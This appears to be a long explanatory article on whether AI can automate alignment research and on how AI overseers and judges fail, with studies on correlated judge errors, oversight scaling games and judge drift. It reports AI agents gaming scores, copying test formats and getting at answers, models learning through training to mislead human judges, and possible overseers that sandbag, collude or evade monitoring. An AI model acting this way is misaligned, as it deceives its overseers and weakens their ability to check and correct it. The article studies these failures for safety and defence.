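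Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see results and revise their ideas throughout the search, while the researchers could not. The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, and picking the highest favours lucky ones. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. The sample of researchers may also have missed the strongest ones, since those at leading AI companies may have more time and resources to develop ideas.

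In another comparison, 30 runs began from a human idea and 30 from whatever the agents chose. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents may not need a person to set their direction. But both groups had read the same published work by human researchers, and it shaped what they tried. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods built on one existing approach. In a single trial without the literature survey, agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 29.4%.

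A second monitor examined the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents copied the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the cheating became a reported method. But the monitoring relied on the same model that did the research, so it may have missed tricks that this model does not recognise as cheating.

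In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for this audit, so the score does not show that the rest of Anthropic's safety training is nearly redundant.

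### Why these problems suited automation

In both experiments, a program could score ideas without human input, so the agents could try many ideas and discard most of them, and nobody had to recognise a good one in advance. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision for this reason, and that most alignment problems are not as neat.

People had already done much of the judging when they built the tests. In the August study, they chose which failures mattered and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each proposed test. Some of the tests used model judges, which a model in training can learn to exploit. New or rare failures may have no test. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would considerably slow a search that depends on 30-minute training runs.

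### Research that people can only argue about

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, argues that the main obstacle may be evaluating the research the AI produces. He wants AI systems that do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, because people may be too few and too slow to keep up if AI speeds up its own development. But if people cannot tell good research from bad, they cannot reliably train an AI to produce good research or notice when it fails, even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone.

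The difficulty depends on the kind of research. Some projects aim to improve a number, as Anthropic's experiments did. Experimental research usually requires more judgment, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. People are fairly good at this because they can settle many disagreements with another experiment. They can't do that with conceptual research, such as overall safety strategies and accounts of how AI might cause harm, so they can only think about it and argue. Carlsmith also counts the 2018 proposals for debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as conceptual. Researchers could test these later, but someone first had to decide that they were worth pursuing.

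Carlsmith would automate experimental research first, then use it to improve how people judge conceptual research. Automated researchers could run many trials of debate and other oversight methods. They could also study how models behave when nobody can check the answer, and look inside them for signs of deception. This evidence about how an AI works could partly make up for weak evidence about its output, much as people trust a colleague partly because they know she is trying to do good research. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the current kind of experimental work could produce a safe AI researcher without major conceptual advances. However, he leaves open how much scalable oversight will help, because conceptual questions have little ground truth.

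### Errors that reviewers approve

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal. They also set aside deliberate sabotage and ask what could go wrong when AI systems with no hidden aims do the research.

Alignment research eventually has to support a judgment about whether the next model is safe. Nobody can measure safety directly, because that would mean giving a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm. Researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and must decide what they can infer from the results about the model in real use. If people consistently get this inference wrong, an AI trained on their approval will learn the same errors, and reviewers who make those errors themselves will accept them.

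Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to spot. Training an AI for reviewers' approval removes only the mistakes they notice. The AI may make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The AI may also produce more work than people can read carefully, or use arguments they cannot follow.

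Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a model is safe but share a doubtful assumption. If each paper independently had, say, a 30% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about six in a million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. Debate and decomposition do not yet have a good way to combine uncertain evidence that is correlated like this. One suggestion is to have AI systems replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings and that people could check more closely.

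In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes, but in oversight research a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often such errors would escape review, and their claim that AI errors are harder to spot than human ones is still a prediction. The tricks in the April experiment are some evidence for it, since the people who designed the test did not foresee them. But the researchers found the tricks afterwards, with the help of correct labels.

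### The optimists' reply

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and co-wrote the April study, has long argued that reviewing research is easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he called this a general principle that also holds for alignment research. He also set the modest goal of aligning a system just capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said that whether the principle holds for the work in question matters more than exceptions in other fields, and that he believes it holds for academic research.

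The April experiment gives this view some support. Wen and colleagues say they understood and verified the agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to devise them. However, they do not report the times, and they already knew from the score which methods to examine. They also expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and suggest training agents to make their work understandable.

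Critics question whether ordinary experience with reviewing supports the principle. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that an AI that learns to produce proposals that look promising to reviewers also learns to fool them. A reply says it is unclear how serious this problem would be for alignment research. The forum post *Note on something from the superalignment section of Leopold Aschenbrenner’s recent blog* points out that someone who can reject bad papers may not be able to tell adequate ones from excellent ones. An overseer deciding whether a model is safe would need to make similarly fine distinctions.

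In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike says that alignment remains unsolved but increasingly looks solvable. Transformer reports that he thinks successive models have become better aligned, but concedes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman. Seth Herd, a researcher at the Astera Institute, told the magazine that good behaviour in a chatbot says very little about more capable systems working independently.

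Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help train AI systems to judge research that has no simple score. This would relieve the shortage of expert reviewers more directly than producing more ideas would. But researchers would still need some cases with known answers to check whether the training had worked. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ended, so the model could not already know the solution.

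### From proposing ideas to checking them

Automation can save a lot of human judgment when a good score exists. Reading all 1,601 methods in the August study for half an hour each would take about 800 hours. Because the tests ranked the methods, a person could read only the ten selected ones, which would take five hours at the same pace. Building and checking the tests takes additional time, but people can reuse them for many methods.

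If people had no score they could trust, they would have to read far more of the work themselves or rely on another AI's selection. More ideas would then mean more checking. People would also still have to make the hardest decisions, which are what to measure, whether a higher score means a safer model, and how much they can infer from the evidence about a system nobody has used yet. The people best able to make those decisions are mostly the few hundred researchers whose time automation is supposed to save.

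## How AI overseers fail

When AI systems do more of the checking, people see less of the work themselves and depend more on how well those systems perform. Two AI overseers may make the same mistakes. An overseer may be less capable than the system it checks, lack information it needs, or not try to do the job properly. A model in training may also learn to exploit an overseer's mistakes.

### Two overseers with the same blind spots

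Suppose an organisation has two AI systems check every piece of work, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their errors are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If they tend to miss the same faults, the share is

p² + φp(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate and φ (phi) is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both systems always miss the same faults. At 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 10,000 faults, 550 would get through instead of 100. The second overseer is still worth having, because it catches 450 of the 1,000 faults that the first one misses. An independent one would catch 900.

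Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are, correcting for agreement by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they instead agree in this way on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5, as with the two overseers above. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers.

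Goel and colleagues then had nine model judges mark answers by 39 models to thousands of difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because the more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family as correct and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

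A judge is unlikely to notice a mistake that it would have made itself, so this favouritism does not require loyalty, and hiding the author's name would not solve the problem.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The study does not establish why, although harder questions explained little of the trend. When a weaker model trained a stronger one, the stronger model improved more if their mistakes differed, presumably because the weaker model then had something to add.

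### More judges, few extra votes

If two judges aren't enough, an organisation can use a larger panel. A common way to estimate how much information the panel provides is to work out how many independent judges it is worth:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)φ)

where n is the number of judges and φ is now the average correlation between their errors. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/φ. With an average correlation of 0.5, no panel can be worth more than two independent judges, however large it is.

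Three studies from 2026 applied this formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of judges to check labels for products in online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers and compared small open models, which anyone can download, with leading commercial ones.

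| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

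Even a unanimous verdict can be weak evidence. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would almost never all be wrong. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

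A panel worth only two or three independent votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, the panel did better than any single judge. In Kohli's study, however, the best single judge matched or beat the panel, and more sophisticated ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. To identify the best judge, an organisation needs some cases where it already knows the correct verdict.

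Using judges from different companies may not make them much more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, judges from different families were less correlated than those from the same family (0.34 against 0.53). The clearest difference was between models of unequal ability, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models.

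Adding the small models did not always make the majority vote more accurate. On one test, the three leading models from different companies were right 93.3% of the time, while the mixed panel, which included the small models, was right 91.5% of the time. On a safety test, the mixed panel did better, 71.3% to 68.0%. Each test had only a few hundred questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

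A majority vote lets weaker judges overrule a stronger one. When the aim is to find faults, it may be better to examine anything that either overseer flags. If two overseers have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the share of faults that both miss is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a strong overseer misses 10% of faults. Adding an equally strong one whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the first's would leave 6.0% undetected. Adding a much weaker one that misses 34%, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with the first's, would leave 4.4%. An organisation that always chooses the two most capable models may therefore miss more faults than one that chooses models with different weaknesses. The weaker overseer would probably raise more false alarms, though, which take human time to dismiss. To choose models with different weaknesses, an organisation has to measure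 how often they miss the same faults in cases with known answers.

### When the overseen system is more capable

An overseer may also fail because the system it oversees is better at hiding faults than it is at finding them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. The overseer's chance of winning is

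1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is how many points higher the other player is rated. Equal players each win half the time. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to prevent it. They rated each model separately on each side of each game and compared these ratings with the models' general Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. In theory, a model's game rating starts to rise only after its general ability reaches a minimum, and stops rising once the model plays as well as the game allows. Between those points, greater general ability may help one side more than the other.

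| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Predicted success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find a hidden enemy in a group | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately hidden fault in a program | Helps the attacker more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | Helps the overseer, hardly the attacker | 9.4% |

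The 400-point gap is in general ability. The success rates come from lines fitted to the results, and fall further at larger gaps. They are much less certain than the decimal places make them look, because the 14 models spanned only 274 points, so none faced an opponent 400 points stronger. Debate's 51.7% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

The games show that the kind of task matters. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because they produced more working backdoors. Those backdoors were no harder to detect than the working ones from less capable models. An overseer of more capable models would therefore face more attacks, but not necessarily subtler ones. Real attacks could spread across many files, which the experiment did not test.

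### The case for a chain of overseers

Instead of overseeing a much stronger system directly, a trusted model can oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. This resembles recursive reward modelling. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table's success rates already assume the best number of overseers for each game.

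Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating on both sides of the game, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. Now suppose the overseer has to oversee a system with 800 more points of general ability than it has.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
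| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller gaps make each step safer, but each extra step adds a chance of failure. Without the overseer's 400-point advantage, a single step would succeed about 1% of the time, and longer chains would do worse. Chains therefore help most when the task favours the overseer, and they can't make up for a task in which cheating is easier than checking.

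Engels and colleagues calculated the results of these chains but did not run any. Their formula treats the steps as independent, but in practice a problem at one step could affect the next. It also assumes that a model can be trusted as an overseer once the previous overseer has succeeded against it, which is a lot to infer from winning one game. Even with a chain, the highest predicted success rate in the other three games was 13.5% at a gap of 400 points, which would be far too low for a system that could do serious harm.

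### Judges that age

A judge may work well when developers test it and then get worse as the models it judges improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models, each in three ways, to recognise the correct answer to difficult maths problems. They trained all nine judges on answers from older models, then tested them on pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, from both older and newer models.

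All nine judges did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. This could have been partly because the newer answers were harder to judge, so Singh and colleagues trained another set of judges on newer answers. The age of the training data mattered too. The new set did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on the new models' work than the judges trained on old answers.

Judges trained on newer answers assessed older answers about as well as judges trained on the older ones, scoring between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better. But nearly all the judges did worse on problems they had not seen in training, in one case by ten points. An organisation would therefore have to update both the questions and the answers it uses to train its judges.

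The judges were small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and larger general models may stay accurate for longer. The study could use answer keys to check the new answers. For work without a key, experts would have to judge each new set of training examples, so people would have to repeat part of the work for every new generation of models.

### Judges that see too little

A more capable judge will not help if it lacks the information needed to recognise a fault. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system found three passages, one of which gave a price range, but replied that the passages did not contain the answer. A judge that was given only this reply approved it all three times. When it was also given the passages, it found the error.

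In a larger test, a middling judge with access to the source material scored 0.336 on F1, while the most capable judge scored 0.217 without it. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that are correct. On another collection, showing the source to three judges raised their scores from 57–59% to 78–80%, where guessing would give 50%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing source.

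A poorly informed judge can do harm if a system acts on its advice. Kumar and colleagues had models revise 1,080 responses to instructions whose requirements a program could check, such as a maximum length. The original responses met 84% of the requirements.

| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Judge saw only the response | 70% |
| No feedback, just an instruction to revise | 87% |
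| Judge also saw the original instruction | 88% |
| Correct list of the failed requirements | 90% |

When the judge saw only the response and not the instruction, its feedback led the models to fix 90 failures but break 331 requirements they had previously met. On a smaller set of responses, each of two further rounds made the results worse. In a more realistic case, the judge saw what the user wanted but not the detailed requirements, and the share of requirements met still fell by eight percentage points.

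Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company, tested 81 predictions, and only 32 met the standard they had set in advance. Their measurements are therefore more useful than the theory behind them. They advise giving the judge the material that the overseen system was supposed to use. The judge may not need all of it, since the most relevant 11% preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors in one test. But an overseer may not be allowed to see that material, for the same confidentiality reasons that restrict outside evaluators at AI companies.

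### Training against the judge

A judge with a small error rate can still accept mostly wrong answers during training if correct answers are rare. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, and five are correct. The judge accepts all five correct answers and only 1% of the incorrect ones, or about ten. Two-thirds of the accepted answers are then wrong, even though the judge was right about 99% of the attempts.

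Training makes the model more likely to produce whatever the judge accepted. If misleading the judge is easier than solving the problem, misleading answers will soon become common. The judge's original accuracy no longer applies, because the model now produces far more of the answers the judge gets wrong. Random errors would partly cancel out, but the model can learn to exploit a consistent preference, such as one for confident answers.

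Models can also learn to mislead human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with standard human-feedback methods and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. Training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead people. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues ran a debate-training experiment in which a model judge's approval rose while accuracy fell.

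*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports similar failures without any change to a model's parameters. Wahi used one AI system to repeatedly rewrite another's instructions for tasks including contract review and checking documents against company rules, keeping the versions that scored best. In one case, the share of explanations that a judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system had become no better at finding problems. In another, a software bug had marked some correct verdicts as wrong, and the optimising system removed correct rules about tax clauses to make its results match the faulty labels.

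Wahi tried to improve an AI judge of code quality. Four rewrites of its scoring instructions failed to raise its agreement with the reference scores above the original 46.3%, but making it write its reasons before giving a score raised agreement to 51.9%. Most of the reference scores came from another model that Wahi had adjusted to match human experts, so agreement with them only approximates agreement with people.

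Wahi mainly recommends letting the judge advise but basing the final decision on fixed, non-AI checks. A program can run tests, verify that an output has the required format, or limit how much one revision may change. The judge cannot overrule the program if it rejects a revision. If the judge approves a revision that then lowers the measured success rate, the system restores the earlier version. Wahi also keeps some cases out of the optimisation to see whether improvements carry over to them.

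In about fifty rounds, these checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Wahi also adds test cases that no honest answer could pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The idea came from a case that a writing mistake had made impossible. Agents passed it and scored 100% on the whole set, which revealed that they had access to the answers. Without that access they scored 68.1%.

This is one practitioner's report, mostly about small sets of cases, and it does not show that the same checks would withstand a long training run. Fixed checks are a kind of score, and agents can learn to exploit them, as some did in Anthropic's research experiments. Fixed checks also cover only what a program can test. For example, Wahi found no mechanical way to decide whether two explanations of the same legal problem were equally good. For that kind of question, people still need to inspect new samples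 during training and stop the run when the judge's scores begin to diverge from their own.

### Overseers that might not try

The overseers in these experiments were mostly trying to do their job. A misaligned overseer, one whose aims conflict with those of the people using it, might sometimes have a reason not to. If approving a change would help its own aims, it could read the change less carefully, or report a trivial fault and omit the serious one. It might also favour another copy of itself. Two copies with the same aims might not need to communicate to coordinate, since each could predict what the other would do.

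It is difficult to tell whether an overseer withheld effort or lacked ability, because people may not know how well it could have done. Withheld effort is also hard to detect if it is rare. Suppose an overseer gives honest verdicts on 9,999 of 10,000 items and a false one on the item that matters most. Its accuracy is 99.99%, and a person who rechecks 300 verdicts at random has a 3% chance of examining the false one. Measuring the correlation between two overseers' mistakes on ordinary work will not help much either, because they could make different mistakes there and still both approve the same dangerous change.

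Test results justify caution, but most have other explanations. The favouritism that Goel and colleagues measured could come entirely from shared mistakes. When GPT-5.6 Sol understated an agent's deception in METR's investigation, it may only have adopted the point of view in the record it was reading. In the debate-training study by Wells and colleagues, a critic learned to mislead a judge because training rewarded it for winning. That shows how a bad incentive can produce a deceptive overseer, but not that the critic had lasting aims of its own.

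Capable models have sometimes evaded monitoring, so developers cannot assume that an AI overseer will cooperate. The oversight games provide little reassurance, because the attackers were told to play a part and the overseers were told to stop them.

An organisation can test whether an AI overseer misses more faults in its own model family's work by planting the same faults in that work and in work by other models. Suppose the overseer misses 40 of 200 faults in its own family's work and 20 of 200 in the other models' work. The difference of ten percentage points has a margin of error of about seven, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The test would not show whether the cause was loyalty or similar blind spots, but in either case the organisation should have another system check that family's work.

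A weaker model that people have good reason to trust may be a better second overseer than another copy of the strongest model. It may miss more, but its errors are less likely to match the strongest model's, and it may be less able to carry out a deception. Organisations can also limit the damage any one overseer can do. In Wahi's system, no AI component can both propose a change and apply it, and the AI judge's approval is never enough by itself. This makes it harder for one bad overseer to get a harmful change applied, but not for several with the same aim.

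### Who checks the checker

Someone or something has to check that each of these remedies works. If a second AI system checks the first, a third may have to check the second, and so on. Wahi's system has this problem too, because the AI judge that reviews proposed changes has the same weaknesses as the judges that failed in his earlier experiments.

The usual reply is that no checker has to be perfect, as long as the checks are diverse enough that they rarely fail on the same cases and people at some point compare them with ground truth. Suppose an organisation plants 200 faults and finds that each of two overseers misses 20. The overseers would have about two misses in common if their errors were independent, and about 11 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The organisation can therefore detect a serious overlap with a few hundred known cases and no third overseer.

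But this only measures overlap on the kinds of faults people thought to plant. Both overseers may also miss a kind that nobody has considered, and this becomes more likely as systems do less familiar work. To find those, experts have to examine some real work independently of what the overseers flagged. If the faults are rare, that takes the thousands of reviews calculated earlier.

The ground-truth labels may also be wrong, as they were when Wahi's system deleted correct tax rules, so people have to check them too. Several experts can independently examine a few hundred labels and discuss their disagreements, but they couldn't do this for every verdict an AI overseer gives. Comparing overseers with ground truth can therefore stop the regress, if experts can still establish the correct verdict. Experts also have to keep adding cases, because Singh and colleagues' results suggest that a judge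 tested only on last year's models may be less accurate on this year's.

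## Whether the shortage of human oversight will last

Human oversight will stay scarce if the work that AI overseers leave to people grows faster than tools can reduce it. Three business-school researchers have argued that it will stay scarce, while researchers who build oversight assistants expect computing power to replace much more of the human checking.

### The case for a lasting limit

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI will make most work cheap while checking it stays expensive. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the tasks people do. They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate it is

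c_A = H ÷ (K × (A + P))

where H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the private data a company holds. More computing power or more data makes automation cheaper. The cost to verify the result is

c_H = w × t ÷ S

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time before a mistake would come to light, and S is the experience that experts have built up. A fault that stops a program from compiling shows up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years. Catalini and colleagues count this whole delay, rather than the minutes spent reviewing, because the person who approves the work remains liable until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

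Companies automate a task when c_A is below the wage they would otherwise pay. They check the result when c_H is below B, the most they are willing to spend on checking. If m_A is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, and m_H is the share that people can afford to check, the "measurability gap" is

Δm = m_A − m_H

Suppose AI can do 70 out of 100 tasks more cheaply than people, and people can afford to check 60 of the 100.

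| | People can afford to check | People can't afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper | 45 tasks | 25 tasks |
| AI is not cheaper | 15 tasks | 15 tasks |

The gap is 10 tasks, but AI does 25 tasks that nobody checks. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say the danger comes from the 25 unchecked tasks. They expect companies to automate those tasks anyway, because the companies keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm.

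More computing power moves tasks into the top row, but in this model it does nothing to make human checking cheaper. Checking may even become more expensive, because automation removes the junior work through which people become experts:

yearly change in S = T_m + T_sim − d × S

Expertise eventually settles at (T_m + T_sim) ÷ d, where T_m is the time people spend on routine work that AI could learn to do, T_sim is the time they spend on deliberate practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If AI takes over half of the routine work and nobody adds practice, expertise eventually halves and each check costs twice as much. A company that would pay at most $150 for a check stops checking when the cost rises from $100 to $200. Expertise would decline slowly. If experience fades by 10% a year, expertise would be only about 20% lower after five years, so a company might not notice the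 loss until it needed years to train replacements.

Experts also help automate their own jobs, because their corrections, ratings and code reviews become training data. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. An expert who refuses to provide the data gains little, since a competitor can sell similar knowledge.

Companies could have AI do the checking instead of people. The cost of a check is then the lower of the human cost and x ÷ K, where x is the computation the check requires and K is the available computing power. With enough computing power, the AI check is cheaper. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because an AI checker that resembles the system it checks tends to accept the same mistakes. Their equation for how far AI systems drift from what people intended includes a penalty for AI-led checking, and they assume this penalty is much greater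 than 1.

### What the model assumes

This conclusion follows partly from a definition. Catalini and colleagues reclassify any checking that becomes measurable, such as running a program's tests, as execution, and call only the rest human verification. Better tools can therefore never count as evidence that AI has taken over human verification, because any checking they make measurable becomes execution.

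The definition does not specify how much work will remain, which could be 40% of today's checking or 1%. Catalini and colleagues describe the boundary as retreating, but argue that even 1% could hold back everything else if the other 99% is useless without it. That may be true of a final safety decision, but a company can often sell a product without the last 1% of possible checks.

The model's results on expertise also conflict. The main version holds the expert's wage constant, so losing experience makes checking more expensive. In a later extension, the wage rises faster than experience does, so losing experience makes checking cheaper. For example, if doubling an expert's experience quadruples her wage, her checks cost twice as much. The conflict arises partly because S stands for both one person's experience and the whole economy's expertise. A shortage of experts could well raise wages,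 but the formula does not represent that effect separately.

The warning about AI-led checking has a similar problem. The penalty multiplies the measurability gap, so if AI checks reduce the gap in the equation to zero, the drift is also zero, whatever the penalty. Catalini and colleagues mean that the measured gap closes while the real one stays open, but their equations use one symbol for both. Even if an AI check is worse than a careful human check, it may still be better than no check, which is the alternative when people can't afford a human one. Overseers with correlated errors still catch some of the mistakes that the others miss.

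Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 447*, enjoyed many of the paper's ideas but suspected that AI had written some of it, and thought the economic theory was partly for show. He admitted that he had no way to know. Catalini and colleagues thank four chatbots for their help with the manuscript. The equations are best read as a way to organise the argument, since the authors chose their form and did not fit them to data.

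### Evidence for the two cost curves

There is good evidence that AI can do more of the work. AI accuracy on SWE-bench, a collection of programming problems from real projects, rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year, according to figures that Catalini and colleagues use and Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*. However, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI concluded a widely used version of the test no longer measured coding ability well, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. METR's time horizons, which come from different tasks, also show rapid progress. Both SWE-bench and the time horizons measure ability rather than cost, so they support the cost-to-automate curve only indirectly.

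Nobody has published comparable yearly figures for the effort needed to verify the same kind of work. The code-review study by He and colleagues is consistent with that effort not falling, since reviewers wrote about the same number of detailed reviews each month and took longer over AI-authored changes. However, the study covers only one company. METR's investigation at OpenAI suggests the opposite, since AI agents did in days what might have taken one person decades of reading. Some checking therefore takes much less human effort than it used to, at least when people will accept a less reliable answer.

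Some evidence suggests that AI is reducing employment among junior workers, which could mean fewer capable reviewers later. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, put employment in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of peers. The earlier study found the decline mainly where AI replaced people's work, while employment was stable or growing where AI assisted them. These figures measure employment rather than expertise, and it will take years to find out whether the supply of capable reviewers shrinks.

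An earlier study of robotic surgery, also cited by Catalini and colleagues, is closer to the mechanism they describe. Robots left trainee surgeons with less to do in the operating room, and some had to learn the necessary skills unofficially. But AI could also make training faster, which MIT Sloan's (2026) announcement of the Catalini paper presents as the other half of the paper's argument about junior work.

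### The case for a temporary limit

The opposing case is that computing power can make work easier to check as well as easier to do. *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, an essay by a co-founder of Transluce, argues that AI improves fastest where training data is plentiful. Oversight can produce a lot of data, since researchers can run an AI system millions of times and record what it does. Better descriptions of a model's internal activity also make its behaviour easier to explain, which gives researchers more examples to learn from. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, likewise proposes training specialised oversight agents on large amounts of safety data so they can keep pace with the systems they examine.

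Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* turns this idea into a plan. Suppose overseers want to know when a model sandbags, which means deliberately performing worse than it could:

1. A program generates tasks that fit a description, such as coding problems of moderate difficulty.
2. It gives each task to the model twice, once with a label that says "safety eval" and once without.
3. An AI judge rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10.
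4. The program reports whether the average score was more than 1.5 points lower with the label.
5. The oversight model learns to predict the task description from that result.

People could then ask the trained oversight model for situations in which the score drops, and run the program themselves to check the answers. Transluce wants to create about 100,000 such programs, many of them based on experiments in published papers, and run each with about 10,000 different inputs, which would give a billion training examples. Labeling that many examples by hand, at half an hour each, would take 500 million hours. Running the programs again on a newer model would mostly take computing power.

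This is a plan, and Transluce has not yet shown that the resulting model would work. Transluce says the training data can never be wrong because the answers come from running the programs. The answers do correctly report what each program calculated, but the calculation may not measure sandbagging. The AI judge could misjudge skill, and the label could affect the model for some reason other than sandbagging. Someone also has to decide that a drop of 1.5 points is large enough to matter. Transluce claims the approach covers every oversight question that people can define well. People would still have to define the questions and check that the programs answer them.

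Despite their different conclusions, the two sides agree on some points. Catalini and colleagues also want tools that make AI behaviour easier to check, and in their model such tools lower c_H. Transluce still leaves work for people, and it lists how to evaluate assistants when human judgment is unreliable as an open problem. The two sides mainly disagree about how quickly people can turn vague worries into tests that a computer can run, and neither has measured this.

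### How far faster review can go

The earlier example had 100 reviewers, each with 30 hours a week, and 20,000 items that each took half an hour to review. The reviewers could review only 30% of them. If an assistant cuts the time for a competent review to six minutes, they can review every item in 2,000 of their 3,000 available hours.

If the amount of work then grows tenfold, to 200,000 items a week, the same team can cover only 30,000, or 15%. That is half the share it covered before it had assistants, although each reviewer now gets through five times as many items. To cover everything, the team could spend at most 54 seconds on each item.

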